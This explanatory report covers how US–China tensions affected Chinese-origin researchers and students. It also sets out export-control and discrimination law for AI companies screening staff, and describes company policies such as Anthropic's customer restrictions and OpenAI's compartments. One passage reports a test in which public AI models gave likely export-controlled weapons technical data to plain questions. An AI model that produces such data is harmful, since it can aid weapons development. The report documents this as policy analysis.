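The students who turned away from the United States mostly went to other English-speaking countries. Flynn and colleagues found no rise in enrolment at Chinese universities, which counts against the idea that China's improvement drew them home. Among students from the top tenth of universities, the fall was 5.7 points. The team estimates that about 5,760 Chinese nationals who would otherwise have started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not. That estimate is sensitive to the baseline, since 15% of the roughly 6,900 who entered each year would be about 4,100 over the four years.

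Flynn and colleagues also compared 45,177 US-based researchers who had Chinese names with 228,139 similar researchers who did not. The output of those with Chinese names fell by about 8% relative to the others', and by 11% in American journals. They were also 10% more likely to stop publishing in any given year.

The AI boom may explain part of this. The team lists output, career age and past collaborations among the characteristics it used to match researchers, but not field. Technology companies hired many computer scientists and engineers out of universities in those years, and people who move to companies often publish less or stop. If researchers with Chinese names were concentrated in those fields, their output would have fallen relative to everyone else's even if no one was afraid.

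The study may also help explain the citation losses that Jia and colleagues found. After 2016, scientists in China devoted a smaller share of their references to American papers, relative to British ones, and the drop was largest for recent, highly cited work. American scientists with Chinese co-authors probably get more of their citations from China than their colleagues do, so they would lose the most citations even if their papers were as good as before.

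### Hostility or formal rules

Flynn and colleagues argue that perceived hostility drove these changes more than any formal rule did. They give five reasons, some much stronger than others.

The declines began in 2016, whereas the China Initiative, the trade war and shorter visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields all date from 2018.

The declines also extended to people no rule targeted. Enrolment fell by 2.3 points among students with Chinese names who had never studied in China, compared with 3.9 points among those who had. US-based researchers with Chinese surnames but non-Chinese first names, many of them probably born in America, published about 5% fewer papers.

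Researchers with no recorded tie to China (no co-author, grant, former address or even a cited paper) lost about 8% of their output, the same as researchers with ties. Flynn and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a broad chilling effect. But fear of investigation should affect researchers with ties more. An equal fall is consistent with general hostility, but also with a cause unrelated to China, such as the hiring boom.

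Political geography provides the best of the five reasons. Enrolment of students with Chinese names fell by 3.5 points at universities in Republican-leaning states but did not fall in Democratic-leaning ones. Federal prosecutors and visa officers apply the same rules in both, so federal rules alone would not produce this pattern. The team also obtained application records from two universities. Applications from Chinese nationals fell by about a third relative to other applications at the university in a Republican-leaning state, but did not fall at the other. This adds only a little evidence, because the two universities may differ in many ways besides their state's politics.

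The visa refusal rate for Chinese students did not jump in 2016 relative to the rate for other foreign students. This rules out visa refusals as a simpler explanation, but it does not show that hostility was the cause.

The last reason is how scientists felt and behaved. Flynn and colleagues cite the high levels of fear in the surveys by Lee and Li and by Xie and colleagues, but those surveys date from 2021 and early 2022 and can't show what anyone felt in 2016. Better evidence comes from scientists' citations. American research teams that included someone with a Chinese name became less likely to cite work from China, while American teams on average did not change. No rule forbids citing Chinese work, and it is hard to think of a scientific reason for the difference.

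### What an onset in 2016 implies

The China Initiative cannot have caused declines in 2016 and 2017, because it did not yet exist. It operated for only one full year of the period that Flynn and colleagues studied. Their figures of 15%, 4% and 8 to 11% are therefore estimates of the effect of a general worsening of relations, not of the Initiative. If they are right about the role of hostility, closing the Initiative in 2022 would not have repaired much of the damage.

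But 2016 is suspiciously early even for the election to have caused the change. Most students who started a doctorate that autumn had applied the previous winter and accepted a place by April, before Trump won the Republican nomination. Papers published in 2016 mostly report work from 2015 or earlier. Campaign rhetoric could have put off a few applicants, but it could hardly have cut the number of papers so quickly. Something else may have begun to separate the two groups at about the same time. China's recruitment of scientists abroad was also well under way. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Hostile U.S.-China Relations Are Hurting Science* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the tensions were "very much mutual".

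Jia and colleagues, by contrast, found no divergence until 2019. Both results can be correct, because Jia's team adjusted for Asian surnames, which removes any effect shared by all Asian scientists. On this reading, a change in the political climate from 2016 affected scientists with Asian names, and a second shock in 2019 affected those with Chinese collaborators. The timing of the second shock fits the official campaigns, but NIH's letter and the China Initiative came less than three months apart, so annual data cannot separate their effects. The earlier effect is less certain, because the Asian life scientists without Chinese collaborators did well after 2018.

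### Changing topic to keep a grant

Scientists under suspicion can also respond by changing what they work on. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this response among US-based scientists and engineers who had held at least one grant. The exposed group had published three or more papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013, and the comparison group had worked only with other countries.

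Li and colleagues made the two groups comparable by sorting scientists into bins by field, career stage, funding, output and several other traits, and keeping only those who shared a bin with someone from the other group. This left 6,926 of the 13,104 exposed scientists and 13,685 of the 52,059 others. The results therefore exclude nearly half of the exposed scientists, presumably the least typical ones.

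By the end of 2021, 92% of the exposed scientists were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others, a gap of about 200 people. Asian scientists made up 56% of the exposed group but 64% of those in it who stopped publishing. This implies that about 9% of the exposed Asian scientists stopped, compared with 6% or 7% of their non-Asian colleagues. The losses were concentrated in engineering and computing and in the mathematical and physical sciences. Li and colleagues matched people by field, so a general move of computer scientists into industry cannot explain the gap, though it might explain the one in the study by Flynn and colleagues. Li and colleagues do not know where the people who stopped publishing went, and some may have retired or joined companies.

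In Li and colleagues' analysis, the exposed scientists received 17.5% less federal funding a year than they otherwise would have. This percentage comes from a coefficient of −0.193 on the logarithm of each scientist's funding (e^−0.193 ≈ 0.825).

Taking logarithms is standard, but it can mislead when many scientists have no federal grant in a given year, because zero has no logarithm. Researchers often add one dollar to everyone's total to avoid this problem. If Li and colleagues did this, a scientist who went from $100,000 to nothing would count as a fall of about 11.5 on the logarithmic scale, and the −0.193 estimate could come from fewer than 2% of scientists losing a grant of that size. Total funding would then have fallen by far less than 17.5%. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the exposed scientists also won significantly fewer federal grants.

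A fall in awards would be a chilling effect if scientists had stopped applying, as many of the professors surveyed by Xie and colleagues had considered doing, but not if reviewers had turned down more of their applications. Li and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because they had data on awards but not on applications.

The study measured changes of topic by comparing the journals each scientist cited in new papers with those the same scientist had cited before. A biologist who started citing engineering journals, for example, would have moved a long way. After 2018, the exposed scientists moved further than the comparison group. Those who moved kept about as much federal funding as similar scientists in the comparison group, while those who stayed with their old topics lost more. One of the paper's examples is Gang Chen, the MIT professor whose case prosecutors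 dropped, who went from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

However, changing topic made no detectable difference to the funding of Asian scientists or early-career scientists. In the fields with the most departures, including nanotechnology and digital hardware, it was associated with even larger losses. Each subgroup is smaller than the whole sample, so the analysis could have missed a real effect. But if the result holds, an Asian scientist who gives up a promising line of research to look less suspicious may not protect their funding by doing so.

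### Researchers in China

In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared researchers in China who had worked extensively with American but not European co-authors to those who had worked extensively with European but not American ones. After 2018, citations to the first group's papers fell by 6%, and the number of its papers in top journals fell by about 9%. The team attributes these declines to the "China Initiative", but uses the name for all the restrictions of 2018, including the NIH inquiries, so its estimates don't isolate the effect of the Justice Department's programme.

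This design accounts for the pandemic better than Jia and colleagues' design does. Both groups lived in China and depended on partners abroad, so closed borders should have hurt them about equally. The losses are still similar in size to those among American life scientists, which makes it more likely that politics caused at least part of the American decline too.

American co-authors were hard to replace. Aghion and colleagues estimate that when one of a paper's four authors drops out, the others lose about a whole paper's worth of work, rather than a quarter. They calculate that if the collaborations had continued, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. This is a rough extrapolation, and by the same method China's total output fell by only 4%.

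Flynn and colleagues found no significant fall in output among researchers in China who had relied heavily on American papers. This is compatible with a fall among researchers who lost American co-authors, because a researcher who loses a co-author can still read American papers. The study's data also stop in 2019, before many joint projects would have ended.

### Inventors who worked harder, and AI companies

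Fear may raise output in companies. *National Conflict and High-Skilled Immigrants' Workplace Efforts* (Sim and Hong, 2025) compared inventors of Chinese descent in the United States with inventors of Korean and Japanese descent before and after the 2016 election. The Chinese-descent inventors increased their work effort relative to the others. The effect was stronger among inventors with distinctive first names, in counties with more Trump supporters, and in companies, where inventors depend more on employers to sponsor their immigration than academics do. In a separate national survey, graduates of Chinese descent also reported a larger increase in working hours than graduates of Korean and Japanese descent.

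The comparison group is good because Korean and Japanese immigrants would also have felt any general hostility to Asians or immigrants. But like every difference-in-differences estimate, the result only shows change relative to the comparison group. *Political Sentiment and Innovation*, another study of American inventors, found that immigrants' patenting fell relative to non-immigrants' after the 2016 election. Both findings could be true if immigrants as a whole patented less and those of Chinese descent cut back less than the rest.

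Sim and Hong attribute the extra effort to worry about careers. An engineer who would have to leave the country after losing a job has a strong reason to look indispensable. An AI company that checked for a chilling effect by measuring the output of its Chinese-origin staff might therefore find none, or even conclude that tighter rules had raised productivity.

Fewer doctoral students would affect AI companies more directly. According to *America's Self-Inflicted Brain Drain*, an article in the journal Intereconomics, many immigrants with PhDs at leading American AI companies first came to the United States as graduate students and moved into industry through university networks. Students who chose a university in Toronto or London over an American one in 2018 would have been finishing their doctorates around 2023, just as those companies were expanding. But the 15% fall is an average across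 11 broad fields, and none of these studies gives a separate estimate for AI researchers or for the people who test models for dangerous capabilities.

### Names, and the missing benefit

Software that classifies ethnicity by name makes mistakes, because a researcher called Lee may have Chinese, Korean or English ancestors. If the errors are random, they make effects look smaller. For example, if a fifth of the people labelled Chinese were not Chinese and were unaffected, a true fall of 10% would show up as 8%. The labels also differ between studies. Flynn and colleagues tried to identify Chinese names, while Jia and colleagues and Li and colleagues used the much broader category of Asian.

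Co-authorship is an even rougher guide to origin, and its accuracy depends on how many joint papers researchers require. Jia and colleagues required one, and about 29% of their exposed scientists were Asian. Li and colleagues required three, and 56% of theirs were Asian.

None of the teams measured what the United States gained in security. In *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, Jia, Roberts and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which Stoff and Tiffert found American institutions collaborating with Chinese partners linked to the military, some of them involved in mass surveillance. Ending such projects would be a success for the policy, but it can appear in these studies only as a loss. Some officials might also welcome the damage to Chinese research that Aghion and colleagues found, although it came from the loss of work that both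 countries would have published openly.

Flynn and colleagues accept that the costs must be balanced against national security and suggest that a finer classification of fields would help. Sorting the lost collaborations by the Chinese partner's military ties would help even more, because it would show whether researchers mainly gave up the projects that worried the government or the harmless ones.

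## What US law requires and forbids when staff are screened by nationality

The formal rules on nationality cover far fewer people than the general hostility that Flynn and colleagues described, but an AI company has to obey them. It may make an illegal export if it shows controlled information to the wrong employee, and it may discriminate illegally if it turns away someone whom export law would have allowed to see that information. Several employers have broken discrimination law because they misunderstood export law.

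### The deemed-export rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes the deemed-export rule, which covers the release of technology or source code to foreign persons. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. It is released when a foreign person learns it by inspecting something, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Under this rule, an engineer who explains a controlled chip-making process to a Chinese colleague at a whiteboard in San Jose has exported it to China.

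The Bureau of Industry and Security's reason, given in its *Deemed Export FAQs*, is that working side by side is the most effective way to disclose design know-how. This is hard to dispute, but it is just as true of colleagues who are US citizens, whom the rule does not cover.

Much of the technical talk at an AI company needs no licence, because the regulations exclude published information and the results of fundamental research. For everything else, the employer needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the employee's country would require one, which depends mainly on the Commerce Control List. That list no longer has an entry for model weights, the learned numbers someone would need to copy to run a model. The Biden administration added one in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it. BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's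 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Typing questions into a model has not normally counted as a release either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of software as an export only if technology or source code was transferred. The Commerce Department departed from that position in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. It has since lifted the order, but companies can't be sure it will keep to the earlier position.

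The Commerce rules classify a foreign person by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher born in Shanghai who became a Canadian citizen before moving to California on a work visa therefore counts as Canadian. Refugees and asylees, like US citizens and permanent residents, are not foreign persons under these rules.

Current employment can matter as well as nationality. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. If a visitor is on leave from a listed organisation, BIS treats a release to the visitor as a release to the organisation, and the licence requirement extends to technology that is otherwise uncontrolled for the visitor's country. Former employees do not trigger this rule. BIS's examples involve Indian nationals, but the same reasoning would apply to a postdoc on leave from a listed Chinese university.

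### Applying for a licence for one employee

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) require a separate application for each person. The employer sends copies of the person's passport, visa and work permit, along with a CV. The CV lists publications and any military service, including compulsory service, and explains every gap in education or employment. In a cover letter, the employer identifies the technology by its control list number and describes exactly what the employee will do with it, and a phrase like "for research purposes" is not enough. The employer must also attach its technology control plan.

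BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion to unauthorised uses or users and the employer accepts the conditions. The employer then reports every year on the person's visa and job. If the person leaves, the employer should report why, if it knows. The reporting stops if the person gets a green card, because the employer no longer needs a licence. A green card doesn't change the employee's knowledge or family ties, so the rule is at best a rough guide to who is a risk.

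This process suits a chip factory better than a team testing an AI model. A chip engineer's employer knows which manufacturing technology the engineer will see, but an evaluator's employer would have to list in advance the technologies it fears the model might reveal.

The employer must also keep the employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Exceptions let employers release certain technology to nationals of some partner countries without a licence, which avoids the wait, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that, even before the employee starts work, the employer must certify on the government's petition form for certain work visas whether the person will need an export licence.

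### The arms rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover weapons and the technical data needed to design, make or operate them. Like the Commerce rules, they treat a release of such data to a foreign person as an export, but under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50* it is an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. The Shanghai-born Canadian therefore counts as Canadian under the Commerce rules but as both Chinese and Canadian under ITAR. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* adds that the State Department considers country of birth, which this regulation does not mention.

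Caltech's *DDTC Country Policies and Embargoes* lists China, including Hong Kong, among the countries for which US policy is to deny licences under the arms rules. For a Chinese national, those rules come close to a ban, while the Commerce rules usually mean paperwork and delay.

Both sets of rules extend to biology. The Commerce list includes know-how for producing many dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the arms list includes certain pathogens modified in ways that would make them better weapons. Neither set of rules covers ordinary biology teaching or published research.

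### When a model's answer is controlled

The definitions of technology and technical data depend on what the information is, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a model's answer can therefore be a controlled export. It reports tests that Law Reform Institute researchers ran with an expert who used to classify weapons information for the State Department. They asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of weapon.

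Models learn largely from public text, and both sets of rules exclude public information, so the article accepts that many answers will qualify for these exclusions. Others may not, because a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and a reply to one user is not itself a publication. The arms rules also treat information as in the public domain only if it is released through certain channels, such as bookshops and public libraries.

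The argument is plausible, but the agencies had issued no authoritative guidance on it when the article appeared. The Institute also built nothing to check whether the answers were right. Information presumably has to work to be "necessary" for producing a weapon, so some answers that looked controlled may not have been.

A biological evaluation makes the problem worse, because the evaluator is trying to get the most dangerous answers the model can give. An expert can take hours to decide whether a single answer is export-controlled, and by then the evaluator has read it. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable for a violation it did not know about. Just Security's article on vetting therefore suggests that labs would probably have to exclude Chinese nationals from certain tests designed to elicit weapons-related answers, though not from access to models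 in general.

This is advice about legal risk, since no regulation mentions such tests or bars anyone from them. It may also leave some of the work open to Chinese nationals. A release occurs only if the foreign person actually learns the technology, so a Chinese national could write the testing software while a colleague reads the model's answers. But it is hard to design a good biological test without ever seeing the answers.

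### What discrimination law forbids

The FAQs state that the Commerce rules do "not regulate employment matters". The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) says the same of the arms rules and warns employers not to cite either set as a reason to hire only citizens. Export law does limit what some employees may see without a licence.

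The Immigration and Nationality Act bans discrimination by citizenship status in hiring, firing and recruitment, unless a law, regulation, government contract or executive order requires it. The ban protects citizens, refugees, asylees and most permanent residents, but not people on temporary visas. Permanent residents lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens after five years of permanent residence. This deadline may matter more for Chinese nationals than for others, because China does not recognise dual nationality and becoming American means giving up Chinese citizenship. A permanent resident who misses the deadline can still see controlled information without a licence but has a weaker claim against an employer who hires only citizens.

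The Act also bans national-origin discrimination by small employers. Employers with 15 or more staff are covered instead by Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which also bans race discrimination and protects visa holders. National origin includes the country a person's ancestors came from. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that it does not include citizenship itself. An employer still may not use a citizenship rule as a pretext for excluding people of a particular origin. A company that declines to sponsor any visas is probably safe under Title VII, but one that sponsors Indian engineers and refuses Chinese engineers for jobs involving no controlled information risks a lawsuit.

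Title VII's national-security exception lets an employer reject someone who has not met a security requirement for the job, if that requirement is part of a government security programme based on a statute or executive order. The usual example is a security clearance. The exception does not cover a company's own fear of espionage, even if reasonable, or an informal warning from an official.

### Employers who misread the export rules

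In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after it kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a project to review documents covered by the arms rules. In 2019 Honda Aircraft agreed to pay $44,626 over job advertisements with unlawful citizenship requirements based on a misunderstanding of both sets of export rules.

General Motors settled for $365,000 in April 2023, after the Justice Department determined that it had discriminated against non-citizens. According to National Law Review, the company had to stop requiring permanent residents to show a foreign passport to be employed, and to keep its export-control checks separate from its checks on permission to work. An employer may still ask for proof of status if the job involves controlled information, but it should explain why and keep that paperwork separate from the paperwork on permission to work.

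These sums are small compared with the civil penalties for breaking the arms export rules, which can exceed $1 million for a single violation. JD Supra's *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements* observes that companies often think it easier to have no foreign persons on staff than to risk an export violation. The companies in these settlements went further and burdened or excluded people who were not foreign persons. A cautious compliance department has a financial reason to make the same mistake, unless someone at the company knows both export control and anti-discrimination law.

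The Justice Department has also changed its priorities. In 2023 it sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that the company had wrongly told refugees and asylees that export law prevented it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in February 2025. That year it relaunched an initiative to protect American workers, which had produced 13 settlements by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* (2026).

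The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers* describes allegations that OpenAI and a subsidiary preferred workers on temporary visas when recruiting for jobs tied to green-card sponsorship. Fewer than ten positions were at issue, so the settlement came to more than $320,000 per position, nearly as much as General Motors paid in total. "US workers" in this initiative include permanent residents, so an AI company that excluded Chinese-born green-card holders could in principle face the same kind of case. But the department has recently focused on employers who favour visa holders.

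### Background reports in California

Most leading American AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports that employers buy from outside investigators. According to Just Security, the Act's main requirements are that the employer disclose in writing what the inquiry covers, get the applicant's written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report.

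Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." His concern is reasonable where the report would reveal a source or warn a real agent. But the right to see a report protects people against false accusations. An employer relying on a secret report might never have learned, for example, that Franklin Tao's accuser had a grudge.

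The same article suggests that the government could do the sensitive part of the vetting and send companies only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for certain AI jobs. Either change would make checks easier, but without some form of appeal, it could also leave an applicant without a job or an explanation, much as NIH's confidential inquiries did to university scientists.

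### Four applicants for one job

Suppose a company wants someone to test an unreleased model for biological risk, and some of the model's answers may be controlled. Four equally skilled people apply.

| Applicant | Needs an export licence to read controlled answers? | Protected from citizenship-status discrimination by the immigration act? | Protected from race and national-origin discrimination by Title VII? | Eligible for a security clearance? |
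|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese national on an H-1B work visa | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chinese-born permanent resident | No | Usually | Yes | No |
| Naturalised citizen born in China | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US-born child of Chinese parents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company must get a Commerce licence before the visa holder reads any answer containing technology that requires a licence for China. If an answer might contain technical data under the arms rules, the State Department would normally refuse a licence, so the company would have to keep the visa holder away from that part of the test. If that part is most of the job, the company can probably choose someone else. It cannot legally reject the visa holder for being ethnically Chinese, and refusing to consider the same person for work that involves no export-controlled information would be much harder to defend. The Civil Rights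 Act of 1866, which federal courts in California have applied to discrimination against non-citizens, might also support a claim. The company also cannot legally favour the visa holder over the other three because of the visa.

Even with the same Chinese passport, the permanent resident can read every answer without a licence. The company may not cite export law as a reason to reserve the job for citizens, or insist on seeing the Chinese passport. It may ask for proof of permanent residency, as long as it asks all applicants about their status in the same way.

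A naturalised US citizen born in China is not a foreign person, so export law gives the company no reason to check anything beyond proof of citizenship. Rejecting the applicant for having been born in China would be national-origin discrimination. A compliance officer could easily get this wrong because the arms export rules count every citizenship a person has ever held, but they do so only for foreign persons.

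The US-born applicant has never been a Chinese citizen, so a screener would notice them only because of their surname, face or relatives. Rejecting someone on that basis would be discrimination by race or ancestry.

Export law therefore restricts only the visa holder, and a company that wants to exclude any of the others needs another legal basis. A genuine clearance requirement would exclude the permanent resident, because the government gives clearances only to citizens, though in rare cases it grants non-citizens limited access. But a company can't decide by itself that a job needs a clearance. A government agency must need the person to have access to classified information, which is not the case when a company tests its own model to decide whether to release it.

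Even a valid clearance requirement would not automatically exclude the two citizens. The government considers foreign relatives and financial interests when it decides on a clearance, so a citizen with parents in Nanjing may wait longer or be refused. But that decision is the government's, so if the company lets other uncleared applicants start the process, it cannot legally reject the Chinese-born citizen because it expects the government to refuse the clearance.

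## Nationality policies at AI companies and the June 2026 order

AI companies can obey both export law and discrimination law and still treat Chinese-origin staff in very different ways. They publish their rules on Chinese customers but seldom discuss how they vet employees, so outsiders know little about the companies' practices. The customer rules are poor evidence about hiring, because when an American company stops selling to a start-up in Beijing, a Chinese-born engineer in its San Francisco office keeps the same job and access.

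| Measure | Whom it affected | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | Customers | Majority ownership by companies based in China or another country Anthropic does not serve |
| Anthropic's identity checks, 2026 | Some customers | A photo ID and a matching picture |
| Anthropic's tracking code, withdrawn by July 2026 | Users of its programming tool | Time zone and apparent links to Chinese technology companies |
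| Tighter vetting at Google and OpenAI, reported in 2024 | Staff and applicants | Unpublished criteria |
| Compartments at OpenAI, reported in 2025 | All staff | Whether a person had been admitted to the project |
| The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Customers and staff | Whether someone was a foreign person under export law |

### Customers and their owners

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not allow customers in China. In September 2025 it also barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in China or another country it does not serve. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. The rule is based on ownership, regardless of employees' nationality, so the Singapore branch of a Chinese internet group would lose access,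 while a Chinese citizen working for a bank in New York could still use Claude at work.

The Information reported that some Chinese businesses had been getting around Anthropic's restrictions. In 2026, Anthropic began asking some customers for a government photo ID and a picture taken with their phone or webcam. The co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, soon after Anthropic announced the policy, though he didn't know whether the policy was the reason. He switched to a rival tool from OpenAI, another American company, which also bans customers in China but did not check IDs.

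Anthropic also tried to identify such users without telling them. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reports that a feature of Claude Code transmitted information based on a user's time zone and possible connection to Chinese technology companies, which had been accused of training their own models on Claude's answers. An Anthropic employee called the feature an experiment, and the company withdrew it after a cybersecurity newsletter exposed it. Singapore, Taiwan and Perth share Beijing's time zone, so time zone alone would be a poor guide to who works for a Chinese laboratory. This measure, too, applied to customers, and there is no sign that Anthropic used it on its staff.

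### Vetting and secrecy inside the companies

In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other companies had begun to screen employees and applicants more closely, fearing that foreign governments would use compromised workers to access data and intellectual property. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which summarises the report, attributes the information to people who worked directly with the companies. Calcalist reports that investors including Sequoia, a venture capital firm with a stake in Elon Musk's xAI, urged the companies they fund to tighten their checks.

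Tighter "vetting" could mean checking every applicant's references and finances, or looking closely only at people born in China. Neither Google nor OpenAI has said how many people it has rejected or reassigned after such checks, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese-origin applicants fail them more often.

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI vetted staff more strictly, required fingerprint scans for sensitive rooms and kept some systems physically cut off from outside networks. It also put important projects into "tents", so that only people admitted to a project could see its code and data. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees could discuss it only with colleagues who had also been admitted. The changes reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025 that OpenAI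 suspected had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident.

Tents restrict everyone's access, so they could make nationality matter less. If only 20 people can see a secret, the company has less reason to worry about where its several thousand other employees were born. But someone still has to choose the 20, and a manager who distrusts Chinese colleagues can leave them out without recording a reason. Engineers who are left out may never learn why. Tents also slow down work, and one insider complained that at first "you either had everything or nothing".

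On 29 April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to nine companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many of them could access model weights, and which roles, if any, the company considered too sensitive for a Chinese national to hold. They also asked how many people in total could access the weights, so complete answers would show what share of those people are Chinese nationals. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) lists all the questions. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) describes the letters as a sign that lawmakers now see insiders, not only hackers, as a security risk.

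A company that lists its closed roles in answer to the question might give evidence to a future plaintiff, because some Chinese nationals are permanent residents, most of whom the immigration act protects from citizenship discrimination. If it answers "none", it might look careless. After the deadline for replies, Just Security noted that company-level figures on foreign researchers were not public.

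The senators' evidence also doesn't match their questions very well. They cited an April 2025 report that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy and pressures those with family or money in mainland China. If that is right, the danger extends to American citizens of Chinese descent, whom a count of Chinese nationals would leave out. It would also mean that some of the employees are potential victims. An engineer whose parents in Wuhan have had a threatening visit is more likely to tell the company's security team if doing so won't end the engineer's career.

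### Yao Shunyu's departure

In the best-known resignation over an AI company's attitude to China, Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, another American employer. He had studied physics at Tsinghua University and Stanford and joined Anthropic in October 2024. He resigned on 19 September 2025 and started his new job ten days later. Anyone who confuses him with another AI researcher called Shunyu Yao, who left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, will think he went back to China.

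In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of his decision to leave Anthropic to its "anti-china statements". He objected particularly to a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He didn't name the announcement, but Anthropic had published its ownership rule two weeks before he resigned. Yao believed most of his colleagues would also disagree with the phrase, but he saw no way to stay.

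The other 60% was "more complicated", and he said most of it involved internal information he couldn't disclose. He mentioned that Anthropic had been his only job in AI and that he did not want one laboratory to shape all his knowledge of the field. He still recommended the company as one of the best places for a physicist to start.

The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) fairly reported that he had left "in part" over the company's statements on China. His percentages are a rough self-assessment, and we can't tell from them whether he would have stayed if Anthropic had chosen different words. He did not describe any vetting, investigation or loss of access. He objected to his employer's public position, which is different from fearing suspicion, so his case fits the definition of a chilling effect poorly. But it suggests that a company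 can lose Chinese researchers through a policy aimed only at customers.

Yao left Anthropic but stayed in the United States, so a count of departures from the country would not include him. He also was not a safety evaluator. On his web page, he describes his research at Anthropic as mostly about improving what the models could do.

### The argument about profiling

People in the AI industry disagree about whether it is too suspicious of Chinese-origin staff or too afraid of seeming prejudiced. The AI researcher Susan Zhang has complained of a "bamboo ceiling", a term Lizzi Lee also used for barriers to promotion in Silicon Valley. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that basic security comes first. Their positions are partly compatible, because the most basic precautions, such as recording who opens which files and limiting who can copy model weights, apply to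 all staff. They conflict when a company has taken these precautions and still wants to exclude certain people.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's story suggests that a company can also be too reluctant to discuss Chinese espionage. Aschenbrenner was a safety researcher at OpenAI until it fired him in 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he wrote an internal memo calling the company's security against theft by foreign actors "egregiously insufficient". He shared it with some colleagues and leaders, most of whom found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The human resources department gave him a formal warning. By his account, as summarised in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, the department also told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist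 Party was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner some months later over a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers and which the company considered sensitive. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company said this was "a firing and not a warning" because it had already warned him over the memo. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but it has elsewhere denied dismissing him over the concerns he took to the board.

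Neither side has published the memo, and the charge of racism is hard to judge without it. If Aschenbrenner argued only that a foreign government could steal the company's models too easily, the charge was unfounded, and Zvi calls it absurd. If he also suggested that particular colleagues were a risk because of where they came from, the charge had more substance. Either way, punishing someone for raising a security problem discourages others from raising them. But OpenAI's discomfort with such concerns does not seem to have lasted long, since by the next summer it was scanning fingerprints and vetting staff more strictly.

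Suspicion can also do harm without any company policy. Business Insider's *Silicon Valley's New Red Scare* describes a woman whom other guests at a party suspected of working for the Chinese Communist Party. One of them argued that even a plausible risk was enough to keep her out. She said she had to stop going to networking events until the talk died down. This is a clearer example of a chilling effect than Yao's resignation, because she gave up something lawful to avoid suspicion. But it is one anecdote, and nobody knows how many Chinese-origin workers in the industry have had similar experiences.

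### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to defend their own software.

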